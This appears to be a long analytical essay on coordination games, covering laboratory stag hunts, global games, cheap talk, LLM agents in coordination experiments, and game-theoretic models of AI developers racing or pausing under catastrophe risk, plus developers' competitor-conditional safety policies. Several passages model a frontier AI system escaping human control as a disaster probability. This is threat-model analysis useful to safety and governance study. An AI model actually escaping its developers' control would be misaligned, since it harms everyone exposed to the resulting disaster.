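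The best-known evidence for pessimism comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Their *minimum-effort game* is a stag hunt with seven levels of participation. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and paid 10 cents per unit. Everyone then received 60 cents plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort anyone in the group had chosen. Each student earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

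If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 when there is more than a 50 per cent chance that all of them will choose 7. A player in a pair therefore needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of one person, while a player in a group of 15 whose members choose independently needs to be more than about 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarises what happened.

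| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16, ten rounds | Efforts varied widely at first; 72% reached the lowest effort |
| Same groups, effort made free | 84% chose the highest effort at once, 96% by the fifth round |
| Same groups, cost restored | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs with a new partner each round | No clear trend |
| Fixed pairs | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |

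Results from the large groups strongly support expecting people to hedge when a project needs everybody. First choices varied so much that someone almost always chose low effort. Those who had worked harder had wasted their effort, and they responded by working less.

Fixed pairs did far better than the large groups with the same payoffs, but they differed in more than size. Each person also had a reason to think about the future, since choosing 7 could teach a partner to expect it next time. Crawford thinks this was the only treatment in which people seem to have tried to influence later choices rather than just predict them. The pairs with changing partners are a fairer test of group size. Their choices did not collapse as the large groups' did, but they did not rise to the top either.

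In the treatment with free effort, nearly everyone was choosing 7 by the time the cost returned, but the groups still fell to the lowest effort level within five rounds. This is discouraging for temporary subsidies, which in theory can end once everyone has joined. One likely reason is that choosing 7 had been safe whatever the others did, so players couldn't tell from it who would choose 7 at a cost. These students had also already seen joint action fail once. A subsidy might work better in a group without that experience, or in one where one person not joining does less damage.

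Van Huyck and his co-authors ran a companion experiment with groups of nine in which pay depended on the *median* effort, the middle one of the nine, so one low choice did very little damage. People earned more when the median was high and lost money by choosing an effort far from it. Nearly all the groups converged completely within five or ten rounds, and the outcome depended on the median in their first round. Crawford describes that starting point as a historical accident. He finds very strong dependence on history in these games and none in the minimum-effort game with large groups.

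A group may keep producing the same result because its earlier rounds influence its later choices or, as Al-Ubaydli points out, because its members differ from those of other groups in some lasting way. A group of cautious people might choose the safer option in the first round and again in the tenth, even if nobody remembered the first. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by assigning starting points at random, which is harder to do outside a laboratory.

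### Private estimates and public news

According to the global-game argument, private errors should push people towards a single cut-off, while shared information can leave two stable outcomes. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment modelled on a speculative currency attack, in which attacking pays only if enough others attack. In some sessions everyone had the same information about the payoffs, and in others each person had a private reading.

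People with common information behaved much like those with private readings. They also used cut-offs, and it was about as easy to predict where they would coordinate. Their cut-offs lay further towards the payoff-dominant outcome than the theory predicts, while those of people with private readings were closer to the prediction. When Heinemann and colleagues changed the payoffs, behaviour shifted in the direction the theory predicts.

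This supports the global game as a rough guide to behaviour but casts doubt on its account of why people hedge. If tiny private doubts drove people away from joint action, removing them should have changed behaviour more. Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, Strategic Uncertainty, and Information Structures in Coordination Games*, found a sharper conflict with the theory. As private information became very precise, behaviour approached the efficient outcome rather than the risk-dominant one that the theory predicts. Participants' stated beliefs may explain this. Those with precise information were too optimistic about what others would do, and those with imprecise information were too pessimistic. Uncertainty about the facts seems to have affected their confidence in each other directly, without the long chain of reasoning that the theory describes.

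*An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* found that uncertainty about the number of players affected behaviour more than private uncertainty about the economic conditions that determined the payoffs. Behaviour was also closer to the theoretical prediction when the number of players was uncertain.

In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels measured strategic uncertainty by looking for people's *certainty equivalents*, the guaranteed amounts they considered as good as taking part. In the running example, someone who joins when the hedge pays less than 5.5 and refuses when it pays more has a certainty equivalent of 5.5. If that person values money in proportion to its amount, they must think there is a 55 per cent chance that the other will join.

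The experiment covered three coordination games and one lottery. From the spread of answers, the researchers estimated how likely coordination was to succeed in a wide range of games, and they predicted the result of many of them with a reasonable error rate. This gives some hope that measured thresholds can be used to forecast joint action. People's choices in the coordination games were related to their risk aversion, which seems to conflict with the result of the lottery treatment of Dal Bó and colleagues. Both results can hold if cautious people hedge more than bold ones but changing how experimenters pay people has little effect on the average choice.

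### Promises in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used a stag hunt equivalent to the running example with a hedge worth 8. Without messages, the 30 participants overwhelmingly hedged. About half the pairs reached joint action when one player could announce a choice beforehand, and about nine in ten did when both could. The announcements were not binding, so cheap talk was enough to produce joint action despite a critical belief of 0.8.

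In that game, however, a hedger gains nothing if the partner joins, and so has no motive to make a false promise. Aumann's objection concerns games in which a hedger does gain. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared both kinds. Communication moved people towards joint action, but its effect depended on the payoffs, and agreements were more fragile when players cared which option the other chose, which supports Aumann. Their version of his game, rescaled, paid 10 for joint action, 7 for mutual hedging and 9 to a hedger whose partner joined. In the sessions without messages, nobody was joining by the eighth round.

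Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, also tested the objection and found a more hopeful result. When senders announced an intention before choosing, messages usually led to joint action, even though a sender who planned to play safe had a reason to lie. Messages were much less effective when senders chose first and announced afterwards.

This fits Farrell and Rabin's reply to Aumann that making a promise can change what the speaker wants to do. That can happen only if the speaker has not yet chosen. Talk therefore helps more than Aumann's argument implies, but people can rely on an agreement more easily when nobody gains by misleading the others.

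### When nobody knows how many are needed

Participants in the experiments above knew what joint action required. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied groups that could pay to avoid a shared disaster but did not always know how much they had to contribute in total.

In a simplified version, ten players can each pay 2 to help avert a disaster that would cost each of them 10. If they know that eight must pay and exactly eight do, any one of the eight who withdraws saves 2 but loses 10, so each does better to keep paying. Now suppose all ten are paying, but they know only that the required number is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Withdrawing saves 2 and raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which costs the player 1 on average. Each player would therefore rather withdraw, although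 all of them prefer paying 2 to suffering the disaster.

Joint action is then no longer an equilibrium, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Joint action becomes stable again if the players can narrow the range of numbers that might be required. If the required number is equally likely to be seven, eight, nine or ten, a player who withdraws loses 2.5 on average, which is more than they save. In this example the dividing line is at five equally likely numbers.

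Barrett and Dannenberg found a dividing line of this kind in actual behaviour. Groups often avoided the disaster when the uncertainty was small, but when it was large, people held back their contributions and the group almost always failed. Better information about the facts may therefore help little until it brings the uncertainty below the line, and then help a great deal. Greater trust cannot replace that information, because when the uncertainty is large, a player who trusts everyone else to contribute still gains by withdrawing.

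### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to run these games with AI language models instead of people. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, each in groups made up only of its own copies. Joining yielded 4 if enough agents joined and 0 otherwise, while hedging always yielded 2. The agents chose in turn, and each could see what the earlier ones had reported.

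The experimenters also corrupted some of the agents by having the simulation reverse every choice they made. The simulation showed the reversed choice to the other agents with a newly written justification and counted it toward the result. The agents didn't know that this could happen. The main comparison concerns groups of five in which three had to join.

| Share of agents with reversed choices | Success judged by original choices | Success judged by reversed choices |
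|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 78% | 12% |

Most of the drop in the right-hand column comes from the reversals themselves, not from a loss of trust. If all five agents choose to join and the simulation reverses three of those choices, only two joiners remain and the project fails, however much the agents trust each other. The agents' own willingness to join declined much more gradually. Because they kept trying to join, uncorrupted agents earned 1.44 on average when 80 per cent of agents were corrupted, less than the 2 they could have earned by always hedging.

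The reports seemed to influence the agents. An agent was about five percentage points more likely to join when the visible share of joiners was ten points higher. Simple threshold rules, under which an agent joins if enough of the visible reports are "join", matched 83 to 85 per cent of 2,852 decisions, but only about 62 per cent for one model, Llama-3.1-8b. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the agents form such beliefs or calculate a threshold. They did not include a condition in which the false reports reached other agents while everyone's real choice still counted, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of misinformation on trust.

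The high rate of joining is weak evidence that language models favour payoff dominance on their own. The instructions told each agent to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which largely settled the choice that a stag hunt is meant to test. Copies of one model may also be far more alike than separate people are. Liu and colleagues warn against extending their results to human trust or social behaviour.

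The gap is even wider for firms. A firm has competitors, investors and staff who disagree, and it can lose real money. These agents played for at most four rounds and had nothing of their own at stake. Experiments like this one would be more informative about firms that let such agents negotiate or make commitments for them. They can also expose a measurement problem that applies to people. An observer who saw only the reversed choices would have concluded that most of the agents had abandoned joint action, although most were still trying to join.

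## Whether AI developers face a coordination game at all

Nobody has a payoff table for the companies that develop advanced AI, so they may not be in a stag hunt at all. If a company does best by racing whatever its rivals do, it will race even when it trusts them to slow down. Trust, promises and a record of cooperation can help only if the company prefers to slow down when the others do.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

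Suppose a company is deciding whether to slow down for the sake of safety. If its rivals slow down, it can take the lead by racing. If they race, it will lose its position by slowing down and barely reduce the danger, because the rivals will build the dangerous systems anyway. Racing is better in both cases, although every company might prefer that they all slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists the investor Marc Andreessen, the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have argued along these lines.

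The danger from AI differs from that of many other risky products. A chemical company that spends more on safety has fewer accidents at its own plants, but an AI company that slows down alone gets little protection if a rival's system can cause the same disaster.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, which is the strongest form of the prisoner's dilemma reading.

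Older models by Stuart Armstrong and co-authors in 2016 and The Anh Han and co-authors in 2020 similarly showed how the advantage of finishing first can make it worthwhile to neglect safety. In the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm decides only once, so it cannot respond when a rival speeds up.

### When mutual pausing is stable

Whether racing is always best depends partly on how likely a disaster is. Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or to build a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any person. If only one builds, it wins. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. With probability q, the winner's system escapes human control, a disaster in which both developers lose 90. Otherwise the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If neither builds, both get 0.

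| Outcome for one developer | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses and the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

When q is 5 per cent, building is better whatever the rival does, because it gives 5 rather than 0 if the rival pauses and −4.5 rather than −14 if the rival builds. Both developers therefore build and get −4.5, although both would get 0 if they paused, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When q is 20 per cent, building alone gives −10, so a developer whose rival pauses should pause too. Building is still the best response to a rival who builds. Both pausing and both building are then stable outcomes, and the game is a stag hunt in which pausing is the joint action.

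If q is the chance of disaster, building alone is worth 10(1 − q) − 90q, or 10 − 100q, so mutual pausing becomes stable once q passes 10 per cent. If a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + k), which is 50 per cent if the two are equally large and 1 per cent if a disaster is 99 times as bad. Two executives who agree on q can therefore disagree about which game they are in. One who hopes the technology will greatly lengthen his own life may put k much lower than one who thinks mainly about future generations.

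Public statements do not show whether AI developers face a coordination game. Several developers said in 2026 that they would like everyone to slow down, but they could be in either column of the table, because mutual pausing is better than mutual building in both.

### How much trust pausing needs

Mutual pausing is only just stable when q is slightly above 10 per cent. A developer who builds while the rival pauses loses 100q − 10 compared with pausing, and one who pauses while the rival builds loses 10(1 − q) compared with building. These losses give a critical belief of (1 − q)/(9q).

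| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0.81 |
| 15% | 0.63 |
| 18.2% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.11 |

A developer who thinks the other is equally likely to build or pause therefore does better by building until q reaches about 18 per cent. This makes building risk-dominant below that level, even though mutual pausing is stable from 10 per cent.

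The global-game argument makes the range from 10 to 18 per cent more worrying. If small private errors in estimating q are the main source of doubt, both developers can build when q is anywhere in that range, because each may suspect that the other puts q below 10 per cent.

Large disagreements about the danger make coordination even harder. Suppose one developer puts q at 5 per cent and the other at 30 per cent, and each knows the other's view. The optimist will build whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would have paused with a like-minded rival, but now does better to build as well. Developers face a coordination game only if every developer who could win alone thinks the danger is high enough to justify pausing when the others pause.

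People who favour racing often stress how bad it would be for a particular rival to win. In this model, the harm from losing doesn't affect the 10 per cent line, because a developer who considers leaving a mutual pause expects to win. But it does raise how confident a developer must be that the other will pause before pausing itself. If the harm from losing were 30 rather than 10, the critical belief at q = 20 per cent would rise from 0.44 to 0.62, and building would stay risk-dominant until q reached 25 per cent. A rival's victory could therefore be very bad without making an agreement to pause unstable.

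Aumann's objection also applies to promises to pause. When q is 20 per cent, a developer that secretly intends to build gets −10 if its rival pauses and −18 if its rival builds, so it still has a motive to promise a pause.

In the model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Changing this assumption can remove the coordination problem. Suppose instead that each system has an independent 20 per cent chance of escaping control. If both developers build, the chance of disaster rises to 36 per cent and each expects −32.4. Pausing while the rival builds is worth −26, so pausing is better whatever the rival does. With the other payoffs unchanged, this is true whenever q is above about 11 per cent. The developers play a stag hunt only when q is between 10 and 11 per cent.

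A similar change occurs if racing makes the winner careless. If a lone builder would face a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and racing raises that chance above about 29 per cent, building is no longer the best reply to a rival who builds. The carelessness that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect from fragmented industries could weaken the incentive to race, if firms bore enough of the harm and took it into account.

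### Racing and pacing over time

Real developers can change speed and watch what others release, rather than choosing once between building and pausing. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of research on controlling AI and institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

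A firm that *races* always develops at maximum speed. A firm that *paces* stays level with the safety threshold by developing only as fast as safety work allows. Pacing is therefore more like a shared safety standard than a complete pause is.

Fudenberg and Koh determine which outcomes are stable by converting the risk of racing into a single equivalent rate, the *effective hazard*, and comparing it with two cut-offs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed, β is the rate at which a rival's full-speed development reduces them, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of maximum speed.

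To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose α is 40 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent a year, and safety progresses at half the maximum speed. Suppose also that the disaster rate is the same at any distance above the threshold, so that it equals the effective hazard.

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Stable plans | What both firms prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing only | Both racing |
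| 10% to 20% a year | Racing and pacing | Both pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not always racing | Both pacing |

When both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow by an extra 10 percentage points a year, which compensates for a disaster rate of up to 10 per cent. The cut-off is higher for a firm that already leads a rival who never slows down. Slowing to the speed of safety work reduces the leader's profit growth by 20 points a year, so it is worthwhile only if the leader escapes a disaster rate above 20 per cent.

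In the racing-only region, both firms expect more profit from racing than from pacing, so they do not face a prisoner's dilemma, though it may look like one. The conflict is between the firms and everyone else who would suffer the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, but they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about losses to society.

In a true prisoner's dilemma, both firms would prefer pacing together but could not sustain it. That does not happen in the basic model because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up, and can speed up too. When risk is no higher than the upper cut-off, joint pacing can last exactly when both firms prefer it to joint racing, since each can threaten to race forever if the other stops pacing. This threat works like the conditional plan in Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma.

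In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The attempt leaves the leader about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival follows the pacing plan instead, the same slowdown leads both firms to pace permanently. The loss from a failed attempt is small here because the leader stays at the safety threshold during the slowdown and faces no risk there.

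Faster safety research can move an industry from one region to another. If safety advanced at three-quarters of maximum speed instead of half, both cut-offs would halve, to 5 and 10 per cent a year. With a disaster rate of 8 per cent, firms that could previously only race would be able to pace. Keeping level with safety would sacrifice less growth, so a lower disaster rate would be enough to justify it.

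Whether firms prefer to race also depends on how far above the threshold they start. Suppose the disaster rate is 15 per cent a year, firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, and two equally capable firms are already above the threshold. If they are more than about half a year of full-speed development above it, safety will need more than a year to catch up, and both will prefer racing to waiting. Delay can therefore remove the chance to pace even though neither firm's preferences have changed.

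### Hidden capabilities

A company may use its most capable models internally for months before the public sees them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed lag before new capabilities become visible, earn money and create risk. The lag means a company can secretly break an agreement and build a lead before its rival responds.

The longest lag at which pacing can be sustained depends on how dangerous racing is. With the same invented growth and discount rates, their formula gives the following limits.

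| Disaster rate above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | 6 months |
| 12% a year | 13 months |
| 15% a year | 3.1 years |
| 18% a year | 7.1 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any lag |

The lag lengths depend on the invented rates, but in general, firms that only slightly prefer pacing need to see each other's progress quickly, while firms that fear a disaster more can tolerate a longer lag. If the lag exceeds what they can tolerate, the firms face the prisoner's dilemma that was missing from the basic model. Both still prefer joint pacing, but neither can rely on it, because the other can gain by cheating before anyone notices.

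The same companies can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how secret their progress is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator work inside the company. This could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without changing what the firms want. In the racing-only region, however, transparency would not help, because the firms do not want to pace.

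### When stopping is final

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had studied a harsher case a month earlier in *Racing to Ruin*. They assume that a firm cannot restart once it has stopped, and that the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. The danger therefore ends only when both firms stop.

In this model, one race can pass through several games. For example, the growth rates could stay at 40 and 20 per cent while the disaster rate starts at 5 per cent a year and doubles with each year of development.

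| Years of development | Disaster rate | What the firms want |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 5% to 20% | Both prefer that both continue |
| 2 to 3 | 20% to 40% | Both prefer a joint stop, but each would continue if the other stopped |
| After 3 | Above 40% | Each would stop if it knew that the other had |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma during the third year and a coordination problem only after it ends. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at the three-year mark in every equilibrium, because a firm that stops then knows its rival will notice and follow. Competition therefore keeps them racing through one dangerous year, but not indefinitely.

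Slow news can remove this assurance. If a firm learns only after a long lag that its rival has stopped, the first to stop gives up profits while the danger continues. If the lag is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. With a shorter lag, a firm may still hold out in the hope that the other will stop first, but the expected time before one stops shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

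Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that some rivals would never stop, whatever happened. How much a firm trusts its rival now matters directly. In their numerical example, further development causes a disaster after one year on average, if the model's unit of time is a year. With an average detection lag of two years, their formulas divide the firm's belief about its rival into three ranges:

- Below about 9 per cent confidence that the rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium has both firms racing forever.
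- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, willing firms may stop together or race forever.
- Above about 17 per cent, racing forever is no longer a sure outcome for two willing firms. If the odds that the rival is willing are twice the threshold odds, the chance that both race forever is at most one in four.

These levels are low because the danger in the example is extreme. Better monitoring also has an odd effect on them. At about 8 per cent confidence, firms can stop together if the average lag is longer than about 28 months. Shortening the lag below that makes a joint stop impossible, because each firm then loses little by waiting to see whether the other has really stopped. A firm gains by stopping first and letting the rival follow only when the lag falls to about seven months.

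This seems to conflict with the benefit of transparency when firms can change speed, but the models differ in what a firm risks by cooperating. A firm that has only slowed down can speed up again if its rival cheats, so faster detection protects it. A firm that stops for good can't respond this way, so it gains more by waiting for proof of its rival's cooperation before it stops. A verification scheme is therefore more promising for a reversible safety standard than for a permanent ban.

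### People in an AI race

The models assume that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. They paired online participants, who played companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

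Unsafe development also earned more points in every round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine.

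Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected those more willing to gamble in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that if the only plans are always Safe and always Unsafe, both are stable against themselves when the maximum risk is between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent. Their payoffs also imply a critical belief, which they do not report. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two Safe players expect 59 points each and two Unsafe players expect 27.2 each. When a Safe player meets an Unsafe one, the Safe player expects 5.4 and the Unsafe player 48.6. A player who deviates alone therefore loses 10.4 points if both were playing Safe and 21.8 if both were playing Unsafe,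 so the critical belief that the other player will choose Safe is about 0.68.

| Maximum risk | Best plan | Confidence needed to play Safe | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe, whatever the rival does | None is enough | 64% |
| 60% | The same as the rival's | 0.68 | 56% |
| 90% | The same as the rival's | 0.03 | 56% |

When the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent, the confidence a player needed in the other's cooperation to justify choosing Safe fell from two-thirds to almost nothing, but people chose Unsafe equally often. They chose it somewhat more often when the maximum was 10 per cent. None of the three treatments was a prisoner's dilemma between always choosing Safe and always choosing Unsafe, which would have required a maximum risk between about 13 and 51.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe earned slightly more than two who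 always chose Safe.

### Why the risk made so little difference

Part of the answer is that players had more than two plans. Someone facing a rival who always chooses Safe can choose Unsafe once, gain half a step, and then play Safe for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race, this wins the whole prize at a small risk. Playing Safe throughout is worth about 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once is worth about 103 when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 when it is 90 per cent, so the two treatments look almost the same to a player considering this plan.

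Fernández Domingos and Han find that always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any treatment once players can copy their rival's last move. But their fuller analysis still predicts that players will begin with Unsafe at 60 per cent, while at 90 per cent the only stable plan is to begin with Safe and then copy the rival. A player who follows that plan against a rival who plays Unsafe stays half a step behind and never risks a setback, since only winners and tied players can suffer one. Repeated play explains why people chose Unsafe so often at 90 per cent, but not why they chose it as often as they did at 60 per cent.

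The players' inexperience may explain more. In the stag hunts that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, the critical belief affected choices mainly after several rounds with different partners. Here each person played a single race and learned only at the end whether a setback had occurred, so players could not discover from experience that always choosing Unsafe was a poor plan.

The comparison is also less certain because the treatments ran at different times and had different mixes of nationalities. The researchers ran the 60 per cent treatment in June and July 2024 and the 90 per cent treatment from August to October, and added the 10 per cent treatment later. South Africans made up 23 per cent of the analysed participants in the 60 per cent treatment, 43 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment and 69 per cent in the 10 per cent treatment. The regressions adjust for nationality but cannot adjust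 for every difference between the groups.

After the null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in a regression without interactions between the predictors. People who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. Both patterns fit the view that expectations and history decide the outcome.

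However, two people in a pair can make similar choices without responding to each other. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that accounts for this by allowing some pairs to choose Unsafe more often than others throughout. In that regression, the link between a player's choice and the rival's last choice was less than half as strong as in the comparable main analysis and no longer clearly different from zero.

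The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, it was those ahead who were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Falling behind may tempt people who have been cautious so far, but the experiment does not show that it generally causes unsafe development.

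The experiment also leaves out a shared disaster, the feature that could make AI development a stag hunt. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so a rival's recklessness threatened other players only by reducing their chance of winning the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the disaster ends both firms' profits, which gives each an interest in the other's caution. An experiment with a shared disaster would better test whether people pace when both outcomes are stable.

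In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested seven language models in the same race, with two to five players. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded differently to their rivals' choices and to their own position. Some could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing only the labels for its answers, could change its later choices. A model's Unsafe choice in this game may therefore reflect a miscalculation or the wording of the prompt rather than a judgement about its rival.

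## How developers tie their safety standards to their rivals' conduct

AI companies do not publish their payoffs, but some have published conditions under which they would weaken their safeguards, and several of those conditions concern what rivals do. During 2026 their executives also announced some steps they would take alone and others they would take only together. In terms of the running example, adopting a shared safety standard is the joint action, and a company developing at its own pace under its own rules is the hedge.

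### Conditions in company policies

Leading developers publish *safety frameworks*, which set out the safeguards they will apply once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) analysed these frameworks for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they might judge a model by how much it adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. The table shows the policies of four of the six as of that date.

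| Developer | What triggers the condition | Who judges | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without "measures equivalent to the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic | Lower its own required safeguards |
| OpenAI | Another developer builds or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, if it can "rigorously confirm" this | Lower its safeguards, but keep them stronger than the other developer's |
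| Google DeepMind | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | Google DeepMind | Adjust its recommended security level |
| Meta | A catastrophic scenario could happen without Meta's model | Meta | Treat the model as below its critical threshold |

None of these conditions contains an adoption threshold like those in Granovetter's crowd. Anthropic or OpenAI could invoke its condition because of a single careless rival, but neither is obliged to. OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards without dropping to its rival's level. Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a threshold, since it expects some measures to protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Those measures would need everyone's participation to work, but Google DeepMind does not promise to adopt them if everyone else does. An earlier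 version, from February 2025, warned that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols, but the company removed that line in September 2025.

Anthropic's condition for loosening its safety restrictions became easier to meet over time. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards was enough. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier pledge had contained an exception for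 rivals' conduct from the start, although people often describe it as unconditional.

A condition about the company's lead works differently from one about rivals' safeguards. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing alone. If its lead raised the payoff from joining alone from 0 to 5 in the running example, the critical belief would fall from 0.7 to 0.4. A company in a close race would lose more by pausing alone, so the February policy makes a pause least likely when competition is most intense.

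### When copying a rival adds to the danger

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their conditions with a similar argument, that strong safeguards on one developer's model do little to reduce the total risk if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable but doubt that it often holds. In the case of a terrorist seeking help with a weapon, it holds only if he knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing by using both. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model, so a second unsafe model adds to the harm.

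The reasoning is weakest for a loss of control. If one poorly protected model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, a second one like it roughly doubles the risk of an escape. In the earlier example of pausing and building, when each system could cause a disaster independently, a rival's recklessness usually gave a developer no reason to be reckless too.

Developers may also misjudge each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company that finds its own model hard to assess will know even less about a rival's, especially if the rival keeps some safeguards secret.

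Suppose two developers both have safeguards at level 10 on some scale, and each allows itself to drop to one level above the other. If both judge the other's level correctly, neither drops. But if each underestimates the other by two levels, the first thinks its rival is at 8 and drops to 9. The second mistakes that 9 for a 7 and drops to 8, after which the first drops to 7. Their safeguards keep falling even though each intends to remain the more careful of the two. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change and to share information supporting it, which would give a rival the chance to correct the mistake.

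Such conditions can also protect a standard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing lasts because each firm threatens to race if the other does. But a threat deters a rival only if the rival knows what would trigger it and what would follow. Anthropic wrote that it "might" lower its safeguards and didn't specify by how much, so a rival can predict little about its response. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specified in its condition when it would restore its safeguards, so a brief lapse by one developer could weaken the standard permanently.

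### The statement and pledges of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They explained that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

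John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Publishing the names let senior people at each company see that their counterparts were worried, and that their counterparts could see the same about them. But the statement expressed a wish to have the option of slowing down, and readers could not infer from that how likely any company was to use the option. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no individual actor was willing to stop alone, which would be true in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

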